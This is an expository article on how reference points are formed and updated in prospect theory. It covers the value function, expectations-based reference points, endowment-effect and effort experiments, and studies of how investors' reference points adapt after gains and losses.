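# How reference points are formed and updated

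## What a reference point is and why its location matters

A reference point is the level against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. A salary of $55,000 is a gain to someone who compares it with $50,000 and a loss to someone who compares it with $60,000. The idea is central to prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Economists have since applied it to matters that involve little or no risk, such as wages, working hours and consumer purchases.

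Expected utility theory, the older account, has no reference point. It assumes that people value final wealth, meaning whatever they would own after a gamble or a purchase. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) describes an awkward consequence of this assumption, which Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, and would do so at any level of wealth. Expected utility theory then implies that the same person must turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all, even a billion dollars. That second refusal would be absurd, though the first is ordinary. Someone who counts gains and losses from present wealth, and to whom a loss matters twice as much as an equal gain, would refuse the small bet but take the large one once the prize passes $2,000.

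### The value function

Prospect theory's value function is the curve that gives the felt value of a gain or loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it this form, where x is the distance of the outcome from the reference point:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency of a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. A gain of 10 has a felt value of 7.6, while a loss of 10 has a felt value of −17.1. The exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity. Because it is less than 1, each further unit matters less the further it lies from the reference point. The first 10 of gain adds 7.6, the next 10 adds 6.4, and 10 more on top of a gain of 100 adds only 5.0. Losses follow the same pattern, with the first 10 subtracting 17.1 and the next 10 subtracting 14.3.

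Both properties shape how people take risks. When every possible outcome is a gain, diminishing sensitivity makes a sure sum more attractive than a gamble with the same average. When every possible outcome is a loss, it makes the gamble more attractive, because the extra pain of a bigger loss is smaller than the relief of a lighter one. Loss aversion affects the choice only when a gamble could end on either side of the reference point, and it makes such a gamble less attractive.

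The two parameters come from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, had them choose between gambles and series of sure sums over three one-hour sessions, and paid them a flat fee whatever they chose. They fitted the curve to each student separately and reported the medians, 0.88 and 2.25. Losses also weighed about twice as much as gains in the raw choices. To accept an even chance of losing $25, the median student wanted a possible win of $61. For a loss of $50 the required win was $101, and for a loss of $100 it was $202. A ratio of roughly two to one seems solid for these students, but 2.25 is unlikely to be accurate to the second decimal.

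(The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. The sums below use plain probabilities. The 1992 weights would shift the figures a little and reverse none of the choices.)

### One salary, four reference points

Everything in the formula depends on x, and x depends on the person's reference point. Suppose a firm offers a worker a salary of 55, in thousands of dollars. The worker earns 50 now, earned 58 before a pay cut, expected an offer of 60 and was aiming for 65. Any of the last four numbers could be the reference point.

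| Candidate | Level | The offer of 55 is | Felt value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo: what the worker has now | 50 | a gain of 5 | +4.1 |
| Lagged status quo: what the worker had at some earlier time | 58 | a loss of 3 | −5.9 |
| Expectations-based reference point: what the worker recently believed would happen | 60 | a loss of 5 | −9.3 |
| Goal or aspiration level: what the worker aims for | 65 | a loss of 10 | −17.1 |

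The status quo is the simplest of these and describes many laboratory tasks reasonably well, but it fits ordinary trade less well. *Reference dependence*, a chapter of online notes on behavioural economics, gives the example of a bicycle shop owner, who presumably does not feel each sale as the loss of a bicycle. The lagged status quo is a value from the past, such as a former income or the price someone once paid for a share. An expectation can be a single figure, as in the table, or a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, so a worker who was sure of 60 has a different reference point from one who thought 50 and 70 equally likely. A goal need not be an expectation, since a worker can aim for 65 while thinking it improbable.

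The worker prefers 55 to 50 from all four reference points in the table, since more money always has a higher value on the curve. The location of the reference point matters once the raise comes with a drawback, such as a longer commute. Moving from 50 to 55 is worth 4.1 when measured from the status quo. Measured from the old salary of 58, the same move shrinks a loss of 8 to a loss of 3, which is worth 8.1. (From 60 and 65 the figures are 7.8 and 7.3.) A worker who still measures pay against the old salary should therefore put up with about twice as much inconvenience for the same raise.

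### When the location decides the choice

When a choice involves risk, the reference point can reverse it. *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of an investor who buys a share at $30 and watches it fall to $20. The investor thinks the share is equally likely to rise or fall by $5 next, and can sell now or hold.

If an investor's reference point is still the purchase price, selling locks in a loss of $10, which has a value of −17.1. Holding leads to a loss of $5 (−9.3) or $15 (−24.4), an average of −16.8. That is slightly less bad, so the investor holds. If the reference point is instead today's price of $20, with the same share and the same odds, selling has a value of 0. Holding leads to a gain of $5 (+4.1) or a loss of $5 (−9.3), an average of −2.6, so the investor sells.

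The first margin is small, so the effect is easier to see in dollars. The investor whose reference point is $30 would want about $20.16 to sell the share, while the one whose reference point is $20 would accept about $18.83. The first investor holds only because of diminishing sensitivity, and would be indifferent if the curves were straight lines. As the reference point rises from $20 to $30, the choice changes from selling to holding at about $23.30.

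The reference point matters less after a rise. If the share had gone from $30 to $40 and the investor faced the same $5 gamble, the 1992 function would favour selling from either reference point, narrowly from $30 (7.6 against 7.5) and more clearly from $40 (0 against −2.6).

The investor in these calculations is imaginary, but Kahneman and Tversky had evidence that real people behave similarly. It comes from a pair of problems in their 1979 paper, which O'Donoghue and Sprenger retell. In one, respondents receive 1,000 and then choose between a further 500 for sure and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the other, they receive 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet most respondents chose the sure amount in the first and the gamble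 in the second. The value function reproduces this pattern if people treat the initial payment as already theirs and count gains and losses from there. In the first problem, the sure gain is then worth 237 and the gamble 218. In the second, the sure loss is worth −534 and the gamble −491. The choices were hypothetical, but they are hard to reconcile with a theory based on final wealth. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) extended the point to choices without risk, where changing the reference point also often reverses preferences.

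### What the founders of the theory left open

The economist Harry Markowitz had proposed in 1952 that people value gains and losses relative to their present wealth. He allowed for exceptions: after a recent windfall, the "customary" wealth that a person counts from might differ from what the person now has. For those cases he wanted a formula and admitted to lacking one. "But I do not have such a rule and formula," he wrote, in a passage that Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, quote as the start of a long-running difficulty. (Markowitz had also considered paired problems like the two above, and supposed from introspection that people would choose the same way in both.)

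In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky took the reference point to be a person's current assets in most choice problems, but added that in some situations it is an expectation or an aspiration. In their 1991 paper, they wrote that it usually corresponds to the person's current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people can also influence it. They didn't specify in either paper which influence is strongest in a given situation, or by how much.

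This matters more because researchers cannot observe the reference point. They have to infer it from choices, prices and answers to questions, using a value function that they have assumed. A single choice is consistent with several reference points. An investor who holds the $20 share might be measuring gains and losses from the purchase price of $30, from $25, or from a target of $40, while one who sells might be measuring from $20 or $23. The reference point that separates holding from selling also depends on the assumed value function. It is $23.30 if the function has an exponent of 0.88 and $25 if it consists of straight lines.

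The candidates are also hard to tell apart because they usually coincide. The worker in the table had an unusual year. Without the pay cut and the hopes, the same worker would have earned 50 last year, and would now earn 50, expect 50 and be content with 50. An offer of 55 would then be worth +4.1 on every account, and no amount of data on such workers would help us tell the accounts apart. Most people are in something like this position most of the time, because they mostly expect to keep what they have. Even when the numbers differ, they tend to move together, because past income shapes expectations and people set goals partly by what they think they can get.

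A researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the behaviour can make the theory fit almost any behaviour. If investors hold an asset after its price falls, the explanation is that they are comparing the price with what they paid. If they sell, the explanation is that their reference point has already moved. If workers are resentful after a pay rise, the explanation is that they expected a bigger one. Each explanation may be true, but choosing the reference point afterwards gives the researcher what O'Donoghue and Sprenger call "a powerful degree of freedom", which they observe applied work often takes advantage of. Baillon and colleagues argue that rigorous tests of reference-dependent theories are impossible without a stated rule for the reference point, and that much of the existing evidence fits several different reference points.

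Researchers can address this problem in two ways, which work best together. One is to commit in advance to a rule for what the reference point is, as the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin did when they tied it to recent expectations. The other is to find or create situations in which the candidate reference points differ. For instance, if people are given an object and a good reason to think they will not keep it, what they have differs from what they expect to have.

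### A rule for movement

Time is the other thing missing from the 1979 theory. As Arkes and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Tversky did not specify how the reference point changes as outcomes arrive, although investors and workers make decisions one after another. Reference-point adaptation is the movement of the reference point towards an outcome that has occurred. A simple way to write it down is a recursive rule:

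R(t) = R(t−1) + a[P(t) − R(t−1)]

Here R(t−1) is the old reference point, P(t) is the latest outcome, and a is the speed of adaptation, a number between 0 and 1. For the investor who bought at $30 and now sees a price of $20, a speed of 0.5 gives a new reference point of 30 + 0.5 × (20 − 30) = 25.

The reference point stays at the purchase price (the lagged status quo) if the speed is 0, and jumps at once to the current price (the status quo) if the speed is 1. Two of the four candidates are therefore the ends of a single scale, with partial adaptation between them. The speed affects behaviour even when nothing else changes. With the reference point at $25, the investor holds. If the price is still $20 a month later, the same rule moves the reference point to $22.50, which is below the border of $23.30, so the investor now sells when facing the same gamble.

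The rule is recursive because the past affects the new reference point only through the old one. Two investors who both count from $25 today will count from the same level tomorrow, even if one of them saw the share reach $60 along the way. That is a strong assumption, and so is using the same speed for gains and losses. Several models of share prices assume this symmetry, which Arkes and colleagues set out to test. The rule leaves out expectations and goals.

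The speed also has no meaning without a time period. At a speed of 0.5, the reference point closes 99% of the gap to a new, steady outcome in seven periods, which is a week if the period is a day and seven years if it is a year.

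## Status quo or expectations: the theory and the experiments

The recursive rule moves the reference point only after an outcome arrives, so it cannot represent a person who expected the outcome. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed a theory in which recent expectations set the reference point. They argued that the status quo cannot account for experiences that involve no possessions. For example, someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, though what they own has not changed.

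### The model

Kőszegi and Rabin write a person's utility like this, where c is what the person gets and r is the reference point:

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

m(c) is consumption utility, the ordinary satisfaction of having the thing. The function μ adds the feeling of gain or loss, and has the same shape as prospect theory's value function. Experimenters mostly simplify it to two straight lines, with a weight of η on gains and η × λ on losses. The examples below use η = 1 and λ = 3. Gaining something worth 10 then adds 20 (10 for the thing and 10 for the feeling of gain), while losing it takes away 40. A loss therefore weighs twice as much as a gain overall, close to the ratio that Tversky and Kahneman measured. The formula applies to each good separately, so swapping a mug for a pen counts as losing a mug and gaining a pen.

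When the reference point is a set of possible outcomes, the person compares the actual outcome with each of them, weighted by its probability. Take the worker who receives an offer of 55. If the worker had been sure of 60, the offer is a loss of 5 and the feeling of loss comes to −15. If the worker had thought 50 and 70 equally likely, the offer is half a gain of 5 and half a loss of 15, which comes to −20. Both workers expected 60 on average, but the uncertain one is more disappointed. (Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no evidence on whether the pain of missing the higher figure really does outweigh the relief of avoiding the lower one.)

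What people expect depends partly on what they plan to do, and what they want to do depends on what they expect. Kőszegi and Rabin address this circularity with the concept of a personal equilibrium, a plan that a person will want to carry out once she expects to carry it out. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper who knows the price in advance. If she expects to buy them, going home without them is a loss, and she will pay up to $200. If she expects not to buy them, the payment is a loss, and she will buy only below $50. At prices between $50 and $200, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that she will choose the plan that gives her the higher expected utility beforehand, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. She will therefore buy the shoes at any price below $100, just as she would if she had no reference point.

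In the theory, the reference point also lags behind beliefs. Suppose someone has long expected to receive $100 and learns, five minutes ahead of time, that the money will not come. She still experiences the missing $100 as a loss, because her reference point has not yet adjusted to the news. Kőszegi and Rabin don't say how long the lag lasts. They base the reference point on the beliefs a person has held since she first focused on the decision, and give the researcher wide discretion to judge when that was. März (2016), in *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, found that a simple change in the wording of a problem could shift the moment of first focus, and the reference point with it.

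### How the odds of a swap should matter

Most direct tests concern the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. A status quo reference point explains the effect because giving up the object is a loss. Expectations explain it equally well if owners expect to keep the object. An experimenter can separate the two accounts by leaving ownership alone and changing the odds of keeping the object.

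Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, works out what should happen when a person who owns a mug learns that, with probability q, she will be free to swap it for a pen at the end of the session. Otherwise she takes the mug home, whatever she chose. The pen is worth 1 to her and the mug is worth k.

If she plans to keep the mug, she expects to have it for certain, and keeping it is worth k. Swapping gives her the value of the pen plus a sense of gain from getting it, minus a sense of loss from giving up the mug, for a total of 2 − 3k. Keeping the mug is at least as good as swapping when k is at least 0.5, whatever the value of q.

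Now suppose she plans to swap, and q is 0.9. She expects the pen with probability 0.9 and the mug with probability 0.1. When she chooses, taking the pen is worth 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 3k), and taking the mug is worth k + 0.9 × (k − 3). The pen is better if k is below 1.73. If q is 0.1, the limit is 0.58.

An owner whose mug is worth 0.8 to her would pick the pen if she owned neither. At q = 0.1 her only equilibrium is to keep the mug, which is the endowment effect. At q = 0.9 she can plan either to keep the mug or to swap it, and both are equilibria. When she plans to swap, she expects to have the pen and would feel its absence as a loss. If some owners in her position plan to swap, fewer people keep their mugs and the endowment effect weakens. With the status quo as the reference point, the border stays at 0.5 whatever the value of q.

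The prediction is weaker than it looks, because the theory also allows everyone at q = 0.9 to go on planning to keep the mug. Preferred personal equilibrium determines which plan each person makes, but it predicts only a small change. The lowest ratio of the mug's value to the pen's at which people keep the mug rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so only people who value the mug between half and two-thirds as much as the pen change their choice.

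### Mugs and pens in the laboratory

Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster ran this experiment with 45 people. They gave everyone a mug and flipped a coin in front of them to decide whether their chance of being free to swap it would be 10% or 90%. By Heffetz's account, 77% of those with the low chance chose to keep the mug, against 43% of those with the high chance. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts a difference in this direction, but 34 percentage points is surprisingly large given how few people should change their choice. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be 10 points or 60. In an earlier version with 63 people, who did not see how their chances were decided, the result was reversed: 38% kept the mug at the low chance and 71% at the high chance. People may have guessed that an item they were unlikely to be able to swap was the worse of the two.

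Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, removed ownership from the experiment. Their participants tossed a coin that assigned them a mug or a pen, and had either a 1% or a 99% chance of being able to choose instead. A quiz checked that they understood the odds. Among the first 102 participants, people were somewhat more likely to choose the object the coin had assigned to them, but no more so when the assignment was 99% certain than when it was 1% certain. A second experiment with 434 people found only small differences, often opposite to the predicted direction.

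In later experiments, Heffetz and List told participants that the assigned object was theirs to take home, and set the odds of a free choice at 10% or 90%. One of these experiments was designed to resemble Ericson and Fuster's. When a free choice was likely, 81% of the people with a mug chose the mug, against 50% of the people with a pen, a gap of 31 points. Expectations should have made the gap larger when the assignment was likely to stand, but it fell to 11 points. The change might be due to chance, but the data are precise enough to exclude an effect of the size that Ericson and Fuster found. The larger and more careful body of evidence on exchange therefore went against the expectations theory.

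### Working for uncertain pay

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, tested the theory with a work task. Students counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits for 20 cents a table, and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two sealed envelopes. One held a card for the student's accumulated earnings, and the other a card for a fixed payment, which was 3 euros for half the students and 7 euros for the rest. The students opened their envelopes only after they had stopped working.

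A student who stops at 5 euros when the fixed payment is 7 may receive 5 and feel 2 euros short. Each further table narrows that gap. Beyond 7 euros, more work increases what the student stands to lose if the envelope contains the fixed payment. If expectations set the reference point, students should tend to stop at the fixed payment, and a higher one should make them work more. If the status quo sets it, the fixed payment should not affect how much they work, because it doesn't depend on effort.

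Students with the 3-euro payment stopped at 7.37 euros on average, and those with the 7-euro payment at 9.22. In both groups the most common stopping point was exactly the fixed payment, which about one student in six chose. To check that students weren't stopping there just because the number was prominent, Abeler and colleagues mentioned "3 euros" just as often to another group, but as a possible bonus on top of earnings. Only 3% of that group stopped at 3 euros. However, loss aversion cannot have been as strong as λ = 3 for most students. At that strength, another table is worth nothing to a student who has passed the fixed payment, yet students in the 3-euro group earned more than twice the fixed payment on average.

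Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 318 people. The effect was 36% as large as the original and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Heffetz also questions the design, because each student saw only one fixed payment and may have taken it as a hint about how much work was appropriate. That alone would produce more work in the 7-euro group.

Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, ran versions without this problem. Everyone could receive either $0 or $14 in place of their earnings, and only the probabilities differed between groups. As the chance of $14 rose from one in eight to two in eight and then three in eight, average earnings at the stopping point fell from $7.35 to $4.86, then rose to $8.34. Earnings should have risen steadily if expectations set the reference point, and stayed the same if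 the status quo did. Heffetz knows of no model that predicts a dip in the middle. With about 30 people in each group, the dip may be partly luck, but this cleaner test does not support the result of Abeler and colleagues.

### Too slow, too fast, or not absorbed

One possible reason for the mixed results is that experimenters have misjudged the lag. In *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, Smith (2018) gave each participant a bag of ten marbles, of which either one or seven were blue. Participants who drew a blue marble won a water bottle. Smith then unexpectedly asked winners for the lowest price they would accept for the bottle, and losers for the highest price they would pay for one. Losers with a 70% chance of winning had recently expected to own a bottle, so not having one should have felt like a loss. With η = 1 and λ = 3, they should have offered about 55% more than losers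 with a 10% chance.

They offered $4.22, against $4.12. Winning the bottle had a much larger effect, adding about $3 to its value. But there were only 29 buyers, and the predicted effect of a little over $2 is just within the margin of error. Smith offers two opposing explanations. A few minutes may be too short for a lottery to enter the reference point. Or the reference point may move so quickly that it had already settled on the new status quo by the time Smith asked about prices. If so, there would be hardly any lag, and the person in Kőszegi and Rabin's example would stop minding the missing $100 within five minutes.

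Heffetz hypothesizes that beliefs become a reference point only once they have "sunk in", and he thinks time is the wrong measure of this. In ordinary life, he argues, people get used to a new prospect as time passes, so a lag describes the process well enough. In a laboratory, participants may understand the odds perfectly and still not have absorbed them.

To test it, he repeated the exchange experiment with a water bottle and a chocolate bar, and let a die decide whether people's choices would count. The chance that they would count was either one in six or five in six. Before choosing, everyone rolled the die 18 times and coloured in a square after each roll. Half recorded whether they had rolled a four, the event that mattered for their own prospects, and the others recorded whether the number was odd or even. Both groups spent the same time on the task and knew the same odds.

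Among the 269 participants, those who had recorded odd and even numbers behaved much like Heffetz and List's participants. Their endowment effect was 22 points when their choice was likely to count and zero when the assignment was likely to stand. Among those who had practised the relevant odds, the effect was −6 points when their choice was likely to count and 20 when the assignment was likely to stand, the order that the expectations theory predicts. A further 211 people, who all practised the relevant odds, showed effects of 9 and 20 points. When Heffetz pooled these results with the earlier ones, the practice made a difference that would arise by chance about one time in fifty. He calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the endowment effect changed in the wrong direction without the relevant practice, since beliefs that have not sunk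 in should have no effect.

The same approach did not work in experiments on effort. Heffetz added die-rolling to the $0 or $14 version of the counting task in two experiments, with 127 and 120 people. Participants who had practised the relevant odds worked slightly less under high expectations in the first experiment and somewhat more in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant.

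### People who weigh gains more than losses

All these predictions assume that everyone is loss-averse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, dropped that assumption. A person with λ below 1 weighs gains more than losses and should respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from a loss-averse person. An experiment that averages over both kinds of people may find no effect even if everyone's reference point is based on expectations. For example, if a quarter of the participants become 24 percentage points less likely to swap and the rest become 8 points more likely, the average does not change.

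Campos-Mercade and colleagues therefore measured each person's λ before changing any expectations. In their exchange experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn found one of two objects on their desk and said which of the two they liked more, wanted more and would choose. The more strongly a person favoured the object on their desk, compared with other participants, the higher their estimated λ. By this measure, 76% were loss-averse and 24% weighed gains more heavily than losses.

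Everyone then received one of two new objects and could keep it or swap it for the other. Some knew that their choice would stand. The rest faced a 50% chance that the experimenters would make them swap regardless. If these people tried to keep their object, they had an even chance of ending up with either one, while choosing to swap guaranteed them the other. Loss-averse people should dislike the uncertainty and swap more often. With λ = 1.5, a person should try to keep the object only if it is worth at least 1.67 times as much as the other. With λ = 0.5, this threshold drops to 0.6. When the choice is sure to stand, the threshold is 1 for both values of λ.

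On average, the threat of a forced swap had no effect, and 38% of people chose to swap with or without it. But the effect varied with λ. According to the fitted line, the threat made people with λ = 0.5 about 23 percentage points less likely to swap, and people with λ = 2.5 about 21 points more likely. A status quo reference point predicts no effect for anyone, so this is good evidence that expectations matter. It is stronger evidence than a favourable average would have been, because the measure of λ came from different objects.

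In the other experiment, 500 students in San Diego said how many lines of blurred Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay, some fixed and some uncertain with the same average. When the rate is uncertain, loss-averse people should offer less work, and people who weigh gains more heavily than losses should offer more. Of the 453 students whose answers allowed an estimate, 71% were loss-averse, although for half of the sample the estimate was too imprecise to be sure whether they weighed losses or gains more. All of them then chose how much work to do when they had a 50% chance of receiving their earnings and would otherwise receive either $20 or nothing. They offered about 26% more work when the $20 was likely than when it was unlikely, and the increase was larger for the more loss-averse students.

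Several results still don't fit:

- In the work experiment, people who weighed gains more should have offered less work when the $20 was likely. On average they offered slightly more.
- In the exchange experiment, the effect changed direction at a λ of about 1.5, when it should have done so at 1. More than a quarter of the participants were loss-averse people below that point, for whom the fitted line has the wrong sign. The mixture of types therefore explains only part of the zero average.
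- Loss aversion measured from the students' choices between lotteries was barely related to loss aversion measured from their work decisions (a correlation of 0.09), and did not predict how they responded to expectations.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the lag. Campos-Mercade and colleagues derived their predictions from Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 variant of the theory, in which a choice becomes the reference point as soon as the person makes it.

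### Six rules compared

Baillon and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict on expectations by a different method. They asked 139 students and employees of a university in Moldova to make 70 choices between pairs of gambles, with prizes of up to a week's salary, and estimated which of six rules best described each person's reference point. They also estimated each person's loss aversion, so their result does not depend on everyone having the same λ. (More than three-quarters of the estimates were above 1, much as in the experiments of Campos-Mercade and colleagues.)

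The table applies the rules to a choice between gamble A, an even chance of 100 or nothing, and gamble B, a 25% chance of 75 and a 75% chance of 25.

| Rule | Reference point in this choice | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| Best guaranteed outcome | 25, which B pays at the very least | 30% |
| The gamble itself | each gamble's own prizes and probabilities | 20% |
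| Lowest of the top prizes | 75, the top prize of B | 10% |
| Expected value of the gamble | 50 for A, 37.5 for B | 6% |
| Most likely outcome | 25 | 1% |

The rule that uses the gamble itself as the reference point is Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 variant. Its 20% share is generous because Baillon and colleagues added prospect theory's decision weights, which the original lacks. Without the weights, its share fell to 10%, and the share for the best guaranteed outcome rose to 44%. That outcome is what people can be certain of getting from the options on offer, rather than what they already have or an average of what they expect.

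This design can test whether people adopt the odds in front of them as a reference point while they choose, but it cannot test lagged expectations. The participants did not know which gambles were coming, so they had no earlier beliefs about them, and all six rules use only the current choice and the money already in hand. Baillon and colleagues also left out goals and past choices, as well as preferred personal equilibrium, which their method could not estimate. Some people in the status quo group may have had a lagged expectation as their reference point. All participants knew they would receive a fee for taking part, and anyone who came expecting only the fee would have counted every prize as a gain, as the status quo rule predicts.

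## How a sequence of gains and losses moves the reference point

Baillon and colleagues gave people a series of unrelated gambles, but when outcomes follow from one another, people judge each one against the reference point left by the previous one. Arkes and colleagues measured, in dollars, how far the reference point moves after a gain and after a loss.

### The price that would feel the same

In one study, 138 finance students at Ohio State University imagined buying a share for $30 and being delighted, a month later, to find it at $36. They then said what price today would make them just as happy again, and the average answer was $40.24. Another 141 students imagined a fall from $30 to $24, and on average thought that a price of $21.49 would make them just as sad again.

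At $36, the share was $6 above the old reference point of $30. If $40.24 now feels as good as $36 did, it should be $6 above the new reference point, which must be $34.24. The reference point has therefore risen by $4.24, or 71% of the gain. By the same reasoning, after the loss it fell by only $2.51, or 42% of the loss.

In one variant, the investor sold the share after the first price change and later bought it back at the same price. Arkes and colleagues expected a sale to make the first gain or loss feel finished, and both shifts were indeed larger. In another, the investor held two shares, one of which had risen while the other had fallen. Later, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation*, put the original questions to students in Florida, China and Korea. (They also cite the gap between gains and losses in the published version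 of the first study as $1.73, which matches the working-paper figures used here.)

| Questionnaire | Students | Shift after a $6 rise and a $6 fall | The same, if people think in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, Ohio | 279 | $4.24 and $2.51 | $3.53 and $3.14 |
| Share sold and bought back | 126 | $5.84 and $3.07 | $4.87 and $3.84 |
| Two shares held | 47 | $3.82 and $1.55 | $3.18 and $1.94 |
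| Original questions, Florida | 81 | $3.63 and $2.56 | $3.03 and $3.20 |
| Original questions, China and Korea | 168 | $6.15 and $4.21 | $5.13 and $5.26 |

The subtraction assumes that the value function keeps its shape from one month to the next, and that people judge gains and losses in dollars. The last column of the table uses percentages instead. A rise from $30 to $36 is 20%, so an equally pleasant price today would be 20% above the new reference point, and an answer of $40.24 implies a reference point of $33.53. On this measure, most of the asymmetry in the original Ohio answers disappears, and the later study shows a slight asymmetry in the opposite direction. The questionnaires are good evidence that reference points move, but much weaker evidence that they move further after gains than after losses.

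### Selling prices, with and without real money

Arkes and colleagues also inferred reference points from selling prices. They told 100 students that they had bought a share at $20 and that it had since risen to $26 or fallen to $14. A coin flip would then raise or lower the price by $4. Before the flip, each student named the lowest price at which they would sell. The experimenters drew a buying price at random. If it was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold at the drawn price. Otherwise the student kept the share and took the result of the coin flip. Under these rules, students do best by naming what the share is worth to them. Each student received $20, plus half the trading profit or minus half the loss on randomly chosen shares.

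The implied shift averaged $5.93 after the rise and $5.34 after the fall. Selling the share and buying it back added 39 cents to the shift. In an unpaid version, with a purchase price of $50 and only 81 answers, the shifts were $6.38 and $5.49, and selling and buying back made no difference. As in the questionnaires, the shift was larger after a rise than after a fall, but here the shifts were much closer to the full $6 price change. The $6.38 shift puts the reference point above the current price, which is hard to describe as adaptation.

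These amounts depend heavily on the formula behind them. Arkes and colleagues looked for the reference point R at which selling at the student's price S is worth as much as waiting for the coin flip, where H and L are the two possible future prices:

v(S − R) = ½ v(H − R) + ½ v(L − R)

They used the 1992 value function but lowered its exponent from 0.88 to 0.2, because higher exponents left more answers that no reference point could fit. At 0.2 the curve bends so sharply that a gain of $10 feels only 1.6 times as good as a gain of $1, instead of 7.6 times. As a result, the formula gives a reference point almost equal to the price the student named. For a student who asks $25.74, it gives $25.75.

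The paid results therefore record little more than asking prices. Students who had not sold and bought back asked about $25.75 for a share worth $26 on average and about $14.87 for one worth $14, which gives the shifts of $5.75 and $5.13. A seller with no reference point who asked 31 cents more than the average value of each share would produce the same gap between the shifts for gains and losses. However, when Arkes and colleagues surveyed 46 of the students, over 71% said they had named their true minimum, and the others showed no clear tendency to ask too much or too little.

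The later study repeated the trading experiment with 386 students and calculated their reference points using an exponent of 0.5. Arkes and colleagues had measured exponents of 0.84 for Americans and 0.97 for Asians, but with those values only 20–30% of the answers gave a reference point. Without a sale, the reference point shifted by $6.62 after a gain and $4.92 after a loss for Americans, and by $6.65 and $5.54 for Asians. The asymmetry persisted across dozens of combinations of exponent and loss aversion, but some of it comes from the method. Suppose an American student named the average future prices, $26 after a gain and $14 after a loss. A loss-averse person whose reference point was the current price would accept less than that, so the formula puts the reference point higher, at about $26.27 and $14.27. The shifts would then be $6.27 and $5.73, a difference of $0.54, which is about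 a third of the $1.70 difference observed for Americans.

### Why people might keep a loss open

Arkes and colleagues explain the asymmetry with mental accounts, the economist Richard Thaler's term for the way people group gains and losses. When the reference point moves, a person closes the old account and records the difference between the old and new reference points as a gain or loss. Closing an account is pleasant with a gain and painful with a loss.

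For the share that went from $20 to $26 and will sell at $30 or $22, the total value of the old account and the new one is:

v(R − 20) + ½ v(30 − R) + ½ v(22 − R)

With the 1992 value function and its original exponent, the total is 4.71 if the reference point stays at $20. The total peaks at 4.99 if the reference point moves to about $21.60, and drops to 2.72 if it moves to $26. Arkes and colleagues use whole dollars and give the peak as $22. Some movement raises the total because diminishing sensitivity makes two separate gains feel better than one gain of the same total size. But once the reference point passes $22, the lower selling price counts as a loss.

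After a fall to $14, with later prices of $18 or $10, the total is −10.60 if the reference point stays at $20 and −13.00 if it moves to $14. Keeping it at $20 is best because one large loss hurts less than two smaller ones. If people moved their reference points only to feel better, they would move them by $1.60 after the gain and not at all after the loss. The theory predicts the right direction but far too little movement. Arkes and colleagues attribute the rest to a "tug of reality", which would have to account for most of the shift, but they do not model it.

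*A Model of Mental Accounting and Reference Price Adaptation* also uses mental accounts but gives a different reason why the reference point moves. In this model, the reference price is the book value of something a person has bought but not yet consumed. The reference price adapts to the price that a trade brings to mind, whether or not the change makes the person happier.

If mental accounts matter, selling a share and buying it back should close the old account and speed up adaptation. The later trading experiment gives mixed evidence for this, since the sale slightly increased adaptation among Americans but reduced it among Asians. Arkes and colleagues suggest that Chinese and Korean students were more inclined to expect a reversal, so a sale that drew attention to a gain made them prepare for a loss. In the published version of that study, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2010) report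 only that Americans adapted more than Asians after the sale. They attribute Asians' greater adaptation without a sale to weaker loss aversion, which they estimate at 1.55 for Asians and 1.89 for Americans.

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi proposed another explanation in 2005, which is that investors check their portfolios more often when markets rise, and that checking speeds up adaptation. This may well happen outside the laboratory, but everyone in the experiments learned the new price, so attention to the market cannot be the only cause.

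### Selling winners and holding losers

Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and hold shares that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. Slow adaptation to losses would help to explain it. If an investor who bought at $30 adapts in the proportions found in the Ohio questionnaire, a fall to $20 lowers the reference point only to $25.82, which is above the border of $23.30, so the investor holds. A rise to $40 raises the reference point to $37.07. Selling then has a value of 2.6, compared with 1.0 for keeping the share through another $5 gamble, a much larger margin than with no adaptation. An investor who adapted by 56% in both directions would make the same choices, so the asymmetry is not essential here.

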